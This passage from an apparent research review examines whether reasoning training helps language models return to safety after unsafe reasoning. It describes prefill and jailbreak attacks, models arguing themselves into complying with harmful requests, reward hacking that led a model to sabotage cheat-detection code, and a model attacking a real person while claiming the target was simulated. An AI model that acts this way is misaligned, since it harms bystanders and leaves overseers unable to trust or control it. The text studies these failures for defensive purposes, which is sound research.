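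The repair method, SafeReAct, gives stronger evidence. Without using example refusals, Li and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to make the full model's activations on harmful requests more like the pruned model's, while keeping its activations on reasoning problems the same. On JailbreakBench, harmful responses in four distilled or fine-tuned reasoning models fell from 23–45% to at most 1%, and accuracy on two mathematics tests fell by at most 2 points. The models rarely refused harmless requests. Huang and colleagues found a large loss of reasoning accuracy, so the small loss here suggests that safety and reasoning aren't fundamentally incompatible.

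It also suggests that the ability to refuse was still there, since 300 short training steps brought it back without any example refusals. Whether the training "restored" anything is less clear. If the distilled models never had safety training, the refusals may come from what the base model learned from ordinary text, or from refusals in R1's own responses. Qi and colleagues showed that base models can continue a refusal once someone starts it. So "masked" may be the right word even if no developer deliberately trained the ability to refuse.

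Most of this work is weak evidence about RLVR because the models learned by imitation. The exception is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. SafeReAct reduced its rate of harmful responses on JailbreakBench from 23% to 2%, so the method works on such a model. But nobody measured the model's safety before its reasoning training, so we can't tell whether that training masked anything. SafeReAct also reduced harmful responses from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial one. If safety was masked in these models too, then specialising a model in almost any subject might mask it, not just training it to reason.

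Masking means that a model may still be able to stop after it has begun an unsafe response. But if long reasoning suppresses refusal, asking the model to use reasoning to recover relies on the same process that caused the problem.

### Giving a model longer to think

The best-known evidence that reasoning makes models safer comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The paper varied how much computation two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used while answering, but it didn't compare models before and after reasoning training. More computation mostly means a longer reasoning trace.

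Many of their tests used tasks with an obvious right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with anything. The attacker succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. In another, the model had to answer a question using a web page that also contained hidden instructions. As the models reasoned longer, attacks usually succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The team had not trained the models against these attacks.

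The results were less encouraging for harmful requests. An automated attacker kept rephrasing them and often found a version that did not clearly break the rules. More thinking didn't reliably help with these versions. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since even people often disagreed about whether a response was harmful.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They capped the reasoning trace at lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached the cap, they made it answer, and when it started to end its reasoning early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

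Longer reasoning again helped models ignore instructions hidden in documents. QwQ-32B ignored them about 35% of the time when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens and about 75% of the time when the limit was 16,000. It also got better at protecting a secret given in its prompt, improving from about 60% to 80%. But longer reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

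This contrasts with Tsui's experiments, in which adding "Wait" after a planted mistake prompted many corrections. The difference suggests that more chances to reconsider don't help much unless the model has a clear standard to check its answer against. In the hidden-instruction test, the prompt told the model to ignore other instructions. A harmful request comes with no such rule, so the model must rely on what it learned about harm in training.

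The traces themselves got worse. When Wu and colleagues judged only the reasoning and ignored the final answer, safety on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points as the limit rose. They offer a simple explanation. If each token has at least a chance p of being unsafe, then the chance that a trace of L tokens contains at least one unsafe token is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Assuming a constant minimum risk is crude, but even without that assumption, adding text can never remove unsafe text already there. This measure therefore counts a trace that goes wrong and then recovers as a failure. It matters when users can read the trace, as they can with open models, but it can't show whether longer reasoning leads to more recovery.

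*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that the benefit also fades when attackers can calculate how small changes to their input affect the model, or when they can use images. In the same paper, more thinking time did not make Claude better at classifying manipulated images when it relied on descriptions from an image model that was itself easy to fool.

A more basic problem with using OpenAI's results as evidence for RLVR is that commercial reasoning models receive safety training as well as reasoning training. Zaremba and colleagues say that their tests of harmful requests relied on what the models had learned about OpenAI's policies from safety training. They also say that, to respond safely, a model needs to distinguish instructions from other text, have rules about what is allowed, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the ability to apply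 the rules. More thinking may help a model do this if it already knows the rules, but it can't provide the rules themselves.

Comparisons between commercial and open models have the same problem. Latif and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave unsafe answers to 2.5% to 5.5% of harmful requests, while a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters did so more than half the time. The commercial models are larger and their developers train them for safety, so their low rates don't show that learning to reason made them safer.

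Low rates on direct requests can also mislead. When the team reworded the requests in 20 different styles and used SORRY-Bench's own, stricter judge, Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 23.2% to 58.5% in the worst case. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which isn't a reasoning model, went from 13.1% to 91.5%, so this weakness isn't specific to reasoning.

### When the reward favours the wrong behaviour

In all of these experiments, the reward was meant to be neutral about safety. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study from Anthropic, examined what happens when it isn't. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible.

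The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious requests and reasoning about harmful goals. When asked to work on code meant to detect cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. Later safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it carried out tasks on its own.

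The researchers chose tasks that they knew were easy to cheat on and told the model how to cheat, so the study doesn't show that ordinary RLVR has this effect. But it shows that what a model learns from an automatic check on code can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to code. The hopeful claim about self-correction depends on this kind of transfer, but in this study the transfer made the model less safe.

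The transfer also depended on how the training presented the behaviour. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, even though the reward was the same. If self-correction transfers in a similar way, its effect on safety may depend on what else the model learns to associate with it. How often a model corrects itself in mathematics would then not be enough to predict that effect.

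## Do reasoning models return to safety once their reasoning has become unsafe?

In a recovery test, the researcher starts the model on an unsafe line of reasoning and checks whether it returns to safety. This is the most direct way to test safety recovery, because a count of unsafe answers can't show whether a model began reasoning unsafely and then turned back. However, small choices in the test's design can change the result a lot.

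### How to run a recovery test

The researcher takes a request x and a prefill, which here is the first t tokens of a flawed or unsafe reasoning trace, z₁ to z_t. The model continues the trace from that point and writes a final answer y. A judge, usually another language model, then labels the answer as safe or unsafe. Over many requests, this estimates

P(y safe | x, z₁ … z_t)

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* uses this set-up, with fluent prefills whose reasoning goes in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues use a similar recovery rate, but for traces that became unsafe without a prefill. In a prefill test, the researcher decides how the trace goes wrong and how far it gets.

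The test also needs a baseline, because if a model can't solve a mathematics problem without a bad prefill, its failure after one doesn't measure recovery. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) therefore used only the 131 problems that every model in its comparison had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Safety tests need a similar check, because a model that would comply with a harmful request even without the prefill has no safe behaviour to return to.

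When a model fails to recover from an unsafe prefill that it didn't write, the unfamiliar style may contribute to the failure, as well as the unsafe content. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' own reasoning at fixed points and let them continue. Changes in style could impair recovery, as errors did.

Researchers can avoid this by using the model's own unsafe traces. When Zhang and colleagues did so, none of their three starting models ended safely more than 18% of the time at any prefill length. But using each model's own traces makes models harder to compare, because each one starts from different text. A model that rarely produces unsafe reasoning will also be tested only on the requests that led it to do so, which are probably the hardest ones.

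Recovery also depends on how long the model has been reasoning. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at the 2026 AIME, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the examples it shows, the model often reached the right answer from early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. Unsafe reasoning may also become hard to reverse after a certain point, since *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* found that its outside corrections usually worked if they came within the first one to three steps. A recovery score for a single prefill length could therefore be misleading.

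Finally, the choice of judge can distort the measured recovery rate. Zhang and colleagues compared their guard model with GPT-4o on 2,935 partial traces. GPT-4o's labels matched 94.2% of the guard's unsafe labels, but the guard missed about 35% of the traces that GPT-4o labeled unsafe (904 traces). A recovery rate based on this guard would leave out those traces, which are probably the subtler ones.

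Even rare false alarms can inflate the measured recovery rate. Suppose a model recovers from 5% of its unsafe traces, and 5.8% of the traces the guard flags were safe all along and end safely. Those false alarms would count as recoveries, so the measured rate would be 0.942 × 5% + 5.8% ≈ 10.5%, about twice the true rate.

### Recognising a bad thought and acting on it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested whether models that recognise bad reasoning can also recover from it. They used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and four kinds of unhelpful thought:

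- **Uninformative** thoughts ramble without mentioning anything specific to the question.
- **Irrelevant** thoughts solve a completely different question.
- **Misdirecting** thoughts solve a slightly altered version of the question.
- **Incorrect** thoughts address the right question but reach a wrong answer.

The researchers wrote the uninformative thoughts by hand and took the others from distilled DeepSeek models. For the misdirecting thoughts, they first used OpenAI's o4-mini to alter each question so that its answer changed. The incorrect thoughts came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they excluded from the tests.

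They first gave five distilled DeepSeek models (7 to 70 billion parameters) a question and a thought, and asked whether the thought was any good. The models were usually right about the first three kinds, and larger models did better. They were much worse at spotting incorrect thoughts, even for questions they could solve themselves. They accepted correct thoughts far more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, so they may tend to accept any reasoning that stays on topic.

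The team then placed the same thoughts at the start of the models' own traces and had the models continue from there. Without the inserted thoughts, every model's average accuracy was above 70%. Every kind of thought lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of a model's original score. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most damaging, although the large models had identified them almost perfectly.

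This suggests that models may not recover from unsafe reasoning just because they can recognise harm. A model may know that some reasoning is bad when asked about it, but still continue that reasoning when it appears in its own trace. Tsui's blind spot is a similar gap, though Tsui varied who had made the error, while Yang and colleagues varied the task.

The comparison is a little unfair because the recognition test specified the kind of fault to look for, such as solving a different problem, while in the recovery test the models had to notice the fault unprompted. But a general instruction to look out for mistakes and re-evaluate changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 percentage points.

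Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the bad thought helped more. It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, and by 2 to 13 points for the other kinds. With incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, the models still reached at most about half the accuracy they had without a prefill. "Wait" worked much better in Tsui's experiments, perhaps because many of the errors there were single slips, while these prefills could contain an entire wrong solution.

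The team also read 60 of the 70-billion-parameter model's responses to short irrelevant thoughts, 30 successes and 30 failures. In 16 of the successes, the model stopped and identified that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when writing its final answer, and in the other five it got the answer by luck.

In 29 of the 30 failures, the model reconsidered at least once, but it only checked something within the wrong line of reasoning and never checked whether it was solving the right problem. A model partway through a harmful answer could likewise correct the details without reconsidering whether it should help at all. So even if RLVR makes a model recheck more often, the rechecks may be too narrow to bring it back to safety.

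### Bigger models don't always recover better

Larger models recognised bad thoughts more accurately, but they were not consistently better at recovering from irrelevant ones. When Yang and colleagues used only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest distilled DeepSeek model scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest. The larger models were more likely to continue in the direction of the injected text, perhaps because they are better at picking up where a text leaves off, which is usually useful. With full-length irrelevant thoughts, size made little difference.

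The team also found this pattern in s1.1, a model family that learned to reason by fine-tuning, and in EXAONE Deep, a family that LG trained with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning didn't remove the weakness. It may have reduced it, but the team didn't test the EXAONE models from before their reasoning training.

In a further experiment, the user asked a harmless question, and the researchers inserted one of 200 harmful requests into the model's reasoning trace, along with text encouraging the model to answer it. The smallest model in each of the three families resisted best. When the researchers put the harmful request and nearly the same text in the user's message instead, the larger distilled DeepSeek models resisted better than the smaller ones. How well a model resists harmful text in the user's message therefore doesn't predict how well it resists such text in its reasoning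 trace.

This experiment doesn't quite measure safety recovery, because a model could pass by detecting the change of subject without detecting any harm. Refusing the harmful request counted as a pass, but so did simply answering the user's harmless question, which the smallest models did especially often.

### Which open models resisted best

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models on 179 clearly harmful requests, using 23 kinds of prefill in five versions each. Two guard models classified the responses, and the main figures count an attack as successful only if both classified the response as giving substantial help.

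Almost every model failed on nearly every request in at least one of the 115 attempts. Two of the large recent models did better. Attacks succeeded on 75% of requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking, and on 25% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B when the prefill was in its reasoning trace.

These figures count an attack as successful if any one attempt works, so they can hide many recoveries. If a model recovered 98% of the time and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 115 attempts would still succeed about 90% of the time. The results for the most effective kind of prefill are therefore more informative, because they allow only five attempts per request. The attack success rate was only about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, but for the other models it ranged from 74% for GLM-4.7, a Chinese open model, to over 90% for several. If the five attempts at each request were independent,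 a rate of 74% would mean that a single attempt succeeded at least 24% of the time on average. That is still a serious weakness, but a less severe one than a figure near 100% suggests.

Results for GPT-OSS 120B provide some support for the idea that reasoning can restore safety. When the prefill was in its reasoning trace, the model usually explained briefly why the request wasn't allowed and then refused. When the attack kept the model from reasoning first, the success rate rose to at least 99%. If the short prefill in *Any-Depth Alignment* was outside the reasoning trace, this may also explain why the paper found that it could nearly eliminate gpt-oss's refusals.

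However, OpenAI also trained GPT-OSS for safety, so its resistance can't be attributed to RLVR. The resistance was fragile. When the researchers tailored a prefill to the way the model usually reasons about safety, the attack's success rate rose to 92.2%, so this style of reasoning could evidently lead the model to comply as well as to refuse. A tailored prefill also raised the rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking, from about 32% to 54.8%.

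Size alone didn't help here either. Within most families, small and large models were about equally vulnerable, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family the larger models did worse. Struppek and colleagues suggest that training data and safety training matter more than the number of parameters. But their size comparison counts a model as failing on a request if any of the 115 attempts succeeded. Most models fail on nearly 100% of requests by this measure, which could hide a real benefit of size.

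### Refusing after the harm is done

Struppek and colleagues found that when attacks on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models succeeded, the models typically wrote almost all of the harmful content in their reasoning traces, and often then refused. The content was usually well organised, sometimes as step-by-step instructions, so the researchers counted these responses as successful attacks despite the refusals.

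The recovery rate would count the same responses as successes. Once a judge has found the trace unsafe, the score depends only on the final answer. A model that considers helping for one sentence and then declines gets the same credit as one that writes full instructions in its trace and then declines.

A refusal that comes after unsafe reasoning may still protect people if the company shows users only the answer. But users can read an open model's reasoning traces, so a late refusal doesn't keep them from seeing the harmful detail that came before it. A better measure of recovery would also record how much harmful detail the model wrote before it recovered.

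Subtracting an attack success rate from 100% therefore does not give a recovery rate. Struppek and colleagues' high success rates count an unknown number of late refusals as successes, so they overstate how often these models failed to give a safe final answer. They are still good evidence that the models rarely stopped early enough to avoid writing harmful content.

### Unsafe thoughts and unsafe answers

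In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied traces and answers without prefill. They gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, including ordinary user queries, direct harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two language-model judges scored every trace and answer from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe) on each of 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy. The researchers called a trace or answer unsafe if the judges' average score reached 4 on any principle.

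They use two terms for when the trace and the answer disagree. A "leak" is an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer, which the recovery rate counts as a success. An "escape" is a safe-looking trace followed by an unsafe answer. In one leak, a model worked through the practical details of a violent request before refusing and pointing the user to help. In one escape, the model treated a request as harmless fiction about a video game, then included dangerous real-world instructions in its answer.

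Across all 15 models, the paper's percentages imply roughly 3,500 leaks and 2,000 escapes in 615,000 responses. The table gives approximate counts for seven of the models, calculated from those percentages.

| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% (1,250) | 0.63% (260) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% (640) | 1.69% (690) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84% (340) | 0.79% (320) |
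| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 0.76% (310) | 0.36% (150) |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% (200) | 0.20% (80) |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% (33) | 0.11% (45) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% (8) | 0.03% (12) |

The leak rates are percentages of all prompts, so a low rate can mean either that a model's traces rarely become unsafe or that the model rarely recovers when they do. A recovery rate would divide the number of leaks by the number of unsafe traces.

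The average scores do set a minimum for the recovery rate, though. For DeepMath-Zero-7B, the average of each trace's highest score was 1.4265. Since an unsafe trace has a highest score of at least 4 and any other trace at least 1, the share of unsafe traces can't exceed

(1.4265 − 1) / (4 − 1) ≈ 14.2%

Leaks made up 3.05% of all responses, so the model gave a safe answer after at least 3.05 / 14.2, or about 21%, of its unsafe traces. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 5% for the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. The true rates could be much higher, so these minimums don't show which model recovers more often.

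The table is at most a reason to run a better test of whether RLVR helps. DeepMath-Zero-7B and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which both learned to reason through reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, had far more leaks than escapes, while the distilled DeepSeek models had about as many of each. But Qwen3-8B, which also learned by distillation, had four times as many leaks as escapes (0.24% and 0.06%). These models also started from different base models and learned from different data, so the differences between them may not be due to RLVR.

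Escapes show what recovery rates leave out. Unsafe traces include every leak, unsafe answers include every escape, and both include the cases that were unsafe throughout. Therefore

unsafe answers − unsafe traces = escapes − leaks

On a separate set of 2,000 prompts, the smallest DeepSeek model wrote 551 unsafe traces and 587 unsafe answers. It therefore had 36 more escapes (safe-looking traces followed by unsafe answers) than leaks (unsafe traces followed by safe answers). On another set of about 2,000 prompts from different sources, it had 89 more escapes than leaks. A recovery rate would count every leak in this model's favor but leave out the escapes, which were more common. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero had more leaks than escapes on both sets, with 25 more on the first and 8 more on the second.

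The exact numbers depend on the judges. Li, Hou and colleagues compared the judges with three people on 80 samples, and the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. This suggests that the judges are reliable on typical cases, but leaks and escapes are rare, so the 80 samples may include very few of them. The judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, were also two of the 15 models tested.

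### The same model before and after RLVR

None of these safety studies compares recovery in the same model before and after RLVR on mathematics or code. Their results show that many reasoning models recover poorly, but not whether RLVR made recovery better or worse.

*Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) compares how well a model recovers from flawed mathematical reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B with GRPO on competition problems. One copy practised on ordinary problems, while another also practised on problems with a flawed first step already in its response. The researchers then gave the models 100 new problems that each began with a flawed step. The original model solved 20%, the copy trained on ordinary problems solved 19%, and the copy that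 had also practised on flawed steps solved 24%.

Amjith and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models more susceptible to misleading prefills, but they base this on a difference of one problem out of 100. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so even the 5-point advantage of practising on flawed steps could be due to chance. The scores do suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning did not greatly improve this model's recovery.

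The training was also too light to rule out a benefit from RLVR in general. It lasted 150 steps, with only two attempts per problem for GRPO to compare. The paper describes the starting point as a base model, but the name it gives, Qwen/Qwen3-4B, belongs to Alibaba's finished model, which had already learned to reason by distillation. If the experiment used the finished model, it tested what a little more reinforcement learning adds to a model that already rechecks its reasoning, as the MiroMind comparison did. It doesn't show what would happen to a model that first learned to recheck through RLVR.

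## When does further reasoning lead a model away from a safe answer?

A recovery test begins after the reasoning has become unsafe, so it can't measure how often further reasoning turns a safe response into an unsafe one. In a self-jailbreak, a model recognises that a request is harmful and then argues itself into complying. If RLVR teaches models to keep questioning their conclusions, they might also question a decision to refuse.

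### Arguing past a refusal

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, looked for this behaviour in nine open reasoning models. They describe the models' reasoning training as benign because it covered subjects such as mathematics and code, but the training methods differed between models.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (three sizes) | 7, 14 and 32 billion | SFT |
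| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (Qwen and Llama versions) | 7 and 8 billion | Distillation |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8 billion | SFT and reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 1.5 billion | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | 14 billion | Reinforcement learning |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | Unknown |

Yong and Bach sent each model the 313 harmful requests in a benchmark called StrongREJECT, without a jailbreak. The models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% of the time after it. Between 20% and 60% of the reasoning models' unsafe answers followed a reasoning trace with at least one sentence that argued for complying. Yong and Bach acknowledge that the other unsafe answers need a different explanation.

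In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaks, the model also wrote in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. This is weaker evidence of awareness than it seems, because the judge (GPT-5) had instructions to count a sentence as self-jailbreaking only if the model clearly understood the harm. In a separate test that avoids this problem, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when asked directly. However, all of those requests were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

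These results are much weaker evidence about RLVR than about reasoning training in general. Five of the nine models learned only by imitation. Nemotron was trained with reinforcement learning after distillation, but Yong and Bach compared the model with an ordinary chat model, so the distillation could have caused the whole change. UniReason, which did self-jailbreak, is the best candidate for an effect of reinforcement learning alone. But its starting point is listed only as Qwen3, so it may have started from Alibaba's finished model, which was already distilled.

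### What changed inside the model

Yong and Bach also looked for two directions in the activations of s1.1-7B, one associated with complying and the other with perceiving a request as harmful. To find them, they gave pairs of opposite instructions, such as always to help and always to refuse, to the chat model from which s1.1-7B was made, and compared the resulting activations.

At the last token of a harmful request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B had a strongly positive compliance score, while the original chat model's score was strongly negative. Reasoning training had therefore already shifted the model toward compliance. It is unclear whether the model also represented the request as less harmful at that point, because the result depended on how the researchers calculated the direction used to measure this.

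Across 102 self-jailbreaks that the researchers had checked by hand, a sentence in the trace arguing for compliance raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite each of these sentences until it no longer argued for compliance, the changes almost disappeared (−0.2 and +0.1).

Everything before the sentence was the same in both versions, so the comparison is good evidence that the sentence moved the scores. But it measured activations, not final answers, so it doesn't show how often the model would have refused without the sentence. In another experiment, pushing the activations either towards perceived harm or away from compliance just after a self-jailbreaking sentence brought back refusals. But either push might produce a refusal regardless of what had made the model comply.

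Making s1.1-7B safer took very little data. Yong and Bach trained it again from the chat model, this time mixing 50 examples of safe reasoning from STAR-1 into its 1,000 reasoning problems. Unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9% on StrongREJECT and from 90.7% to 19.7% on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. The model did as well as before on two reasoning tests. When Huang and colleagues trained a larger s1.1 model for safety, it lost much of its reasoning accuracy, so the content of the safety examples and when training introduces them may matter a great deal.

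About 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still had a self-jailbreaking sentence in the trace, but the model refused anyway. Yong and Bach found that its compliance score had dropped, which suggests that such excuses no longer determined whether the model refused.

### Where the judgment changes

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divided each reasoning trace into three stages to find where it went wrong. In the first, risk awareness, the model notices a danger or fails to. In the second, risk analysis, it considers how serious the danger is and what the user might want. In the third, response strategy, it decides what to do.

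Mao and colleagues tested models on 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak. In their main analysis, the model had identified the risk in the first stage of its reasoning in nearly 80% of unsafe answers, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that the model usually overrides its own judgment in the second stage, risk analysis.

These percentages measure the share of a model's failures that are self-jailbreaks, not how often it fails. If a model became better at noticing harm but no better at refusing, its share of self-jailbreaks would rise even though it gave no more unsafe answers. The figures are higher than Yong and Bach's 20% to 60%, probably in part because Mao and colleagues use a broader definition. They seem to count any unsafe answer given after the model recognises a risk, whereas Yong and Bach require a sentence that argues for complying.

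The requests also differed. Mao and colleagues describe the prompts in the WildJailbreak test set as jailbreaks, which often include an innocent-sounding story. A model that accepts such a story has been at least partly fooled by the user. In Yong and Bach's main test, the model had to invent the story itself.

The excuses fall into a few recurring kinds. Yong and Bach found models assuming that the user had a legitimate or educational purpose, treating the request as hypothetical or fictional, imagining benefits, and speculating about legal exceptions. Mao and colleagues sorted their cases into three broader groups:

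- In 57% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, the model decided that a warning would make it acceptable to answer.
- In 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as harmless.
- In 2% to 5%, it got lost in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt and drew a bad conclusion.

The proportions barely differed between DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model distilled from it, or between Qwen3-32B, which was trained with RLVR, and the distilled Qwen3-8B. These comparisons show no sign that RLVR produces its own kind of excuse, although the distilled models may have learned the pattern from their teachers.

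Mao and colleagues' remedy, Chain-of-Guardrails, corrects only the part of the trace that went wrong. One version keeps the model's recognition of the risk but rewrites the analysis and strategy that follow. Training Qwen3-32B this way cut the average success rate of harmful requests and jailbreaks from 39.8% to 6.1%, while average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 85.8% to 84.9%. Training on STAR-1 gave a 14.9% success rate and 77.0% accuracy, though STAR-1 has 1,000 examples and Chain-of-Guardrails used about 14,000.

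The other version, which keeps the bad reasoning and adds a self-check after it, did nearly as well, at 9.9% and 83.6%. The model learned only from the self-check and the final answer, with the bad reasoning as context. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate the bad reasoning as well raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.0% to 22.4%. Evidently, a model trained to imitate the bad reasoning in a trace can learn to go wrong, even if the trace later recovers.

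### Does a refusal look like a mistake to fix?

RLVR may contribute to self-jailbreaking because mathematics rewards favour getting past obstacles to finish the task. A model trained this way might treat "I shouldn't help with this" as another obstacle and revise its refusal the same way it corrects its algebra.

Yong and Bach's experiment with rewritten sentences is consistent with part of this explanation, because it shows that arguments in the trace can shift the model towards complying. But neither study tests whether those arguments come from practice at getting past obstacles in mathematics. The s1.1 models learned by imitating about a thousand worked solutions, with no reward for reaching an answer, and still self-jailbroke. Typical phrases from their justifications, such as "maybe the user", didn't appear in that training data. In more than half of Mao and colleagues' cases, the model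 still judged the request harmful but decided to answer with a warning, which is not much like finding an error and fixing it.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training has nothing to do with reasoning. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which ordinary chat models refused less after fine-tuning on harmless data, and the medical and financial models in Li and colleagues' study also gave many harmful responses. Yong and Bach argue that self-jailbreaking differs from forgetting because the models still recognise harm, but that doesn't seem enough to establish the difference. Models appear to represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so training could weaken the tendency to refuse while leaving the recognition of harm intact.

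One possible explanation is that the model has a stronger drive to comply. s1.1-7B has a high compliance score before it begins to reason, which suggests that the outcome may be partly settled by then and that the excuses come afterwards. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that reasoning about safety is often a "rubber stamp" for a response the model was going to give anyway. The rewritten sentences are evidence against the extreme view that the excuses have no effect.

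Reasoning can also favour finishing the task when models work as agents. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Six of the seven models they compared often went ahead with the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in every sample, even after the researchers added 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real, unrelated person or that the model was on the real internet.

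Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that its target was simulated. Across all the models, the researchers found many clearly invalid arguments that the target was simulated and none that it was real. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes favor the opposite conclusion, so this looks like what the researchers call "motivated reasoning". But the models considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. In the other runs, they stated no objection to overcome. The models also had many kinds of training, so the results can't show that RLVR on mathematics or code was responsible.

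Longer reasoning could lead to more unsafe answers even if it doesn't specifically discourage refusals. Wu and colleagues point out that a longer trace has more chances to become unsafe. This would also make unsafe final answers more likely if models rarely stop complying once they start. Mao and colleagues found that switching on thinking raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for Qwen3-8B, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model, and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model. This agrees with Latif and colleagues' results on smaller Qwen3 models.

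Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, also found that some models refused more often when their reasoning was cut short. They trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations. In reasoning models with poor safety, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed piece of text closes the reasoning. This pattern fits badly with the idea that further reasoning gradually leads a model away from refusing. Disabling 3% of the models' attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens) cut the success rate of harmful requests to below 10%.

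This could still fit Yong and Bach's results. Yin and colleagues put traces of different lengths on a common scale, and averaging them could hide drops that occur at different points in each trace. They also trained the probe on the final token of each example, so its readings from the middle of a trace may be less reliable. But the collapse at the end suggests that the written argument is not the whole cause. Safer models showed little or no collapse. They include Qwen3-Thinking, which Yin and colleagues class as trained by RLVR, so RLVR doesn't make the collapse inevitable.

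Several of these explanations may be true at once. To separate them, researchers could train three copies of one chat model on the same mathematics problems, one with RLVR, one by imitating reasoning traces, and one by imitating short answers with no reasoning. They could then compare how often each copy reverses a clear decision to refuse once its trace has reached one. If the obstacle explanation is right, the RLVR copy should do this most often, even when its traces are no longer than the others' and it was no more inclined to comply at the start.

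### Sometimes the refusal is the mistake

Revising a refusal can also be right. A request to kill a Python process contains an alarming word, but it is an ordinary question about stopping a program. If a model starts to refuse and further reasoning shows that the request is harmless, it should answer.

Kim and Kumar argue that models need to consider both harmful and harmless readings of an ambiguous request before deciding how to respond. In their test of four open models on 1,000 harmful requests, the reasoning mostly stayed safe, but when it became harmful, the answers tended to as well. They think both behaviours contribute to over-refusal, because a model that can't safely examine the harmful reading has to refuse early.

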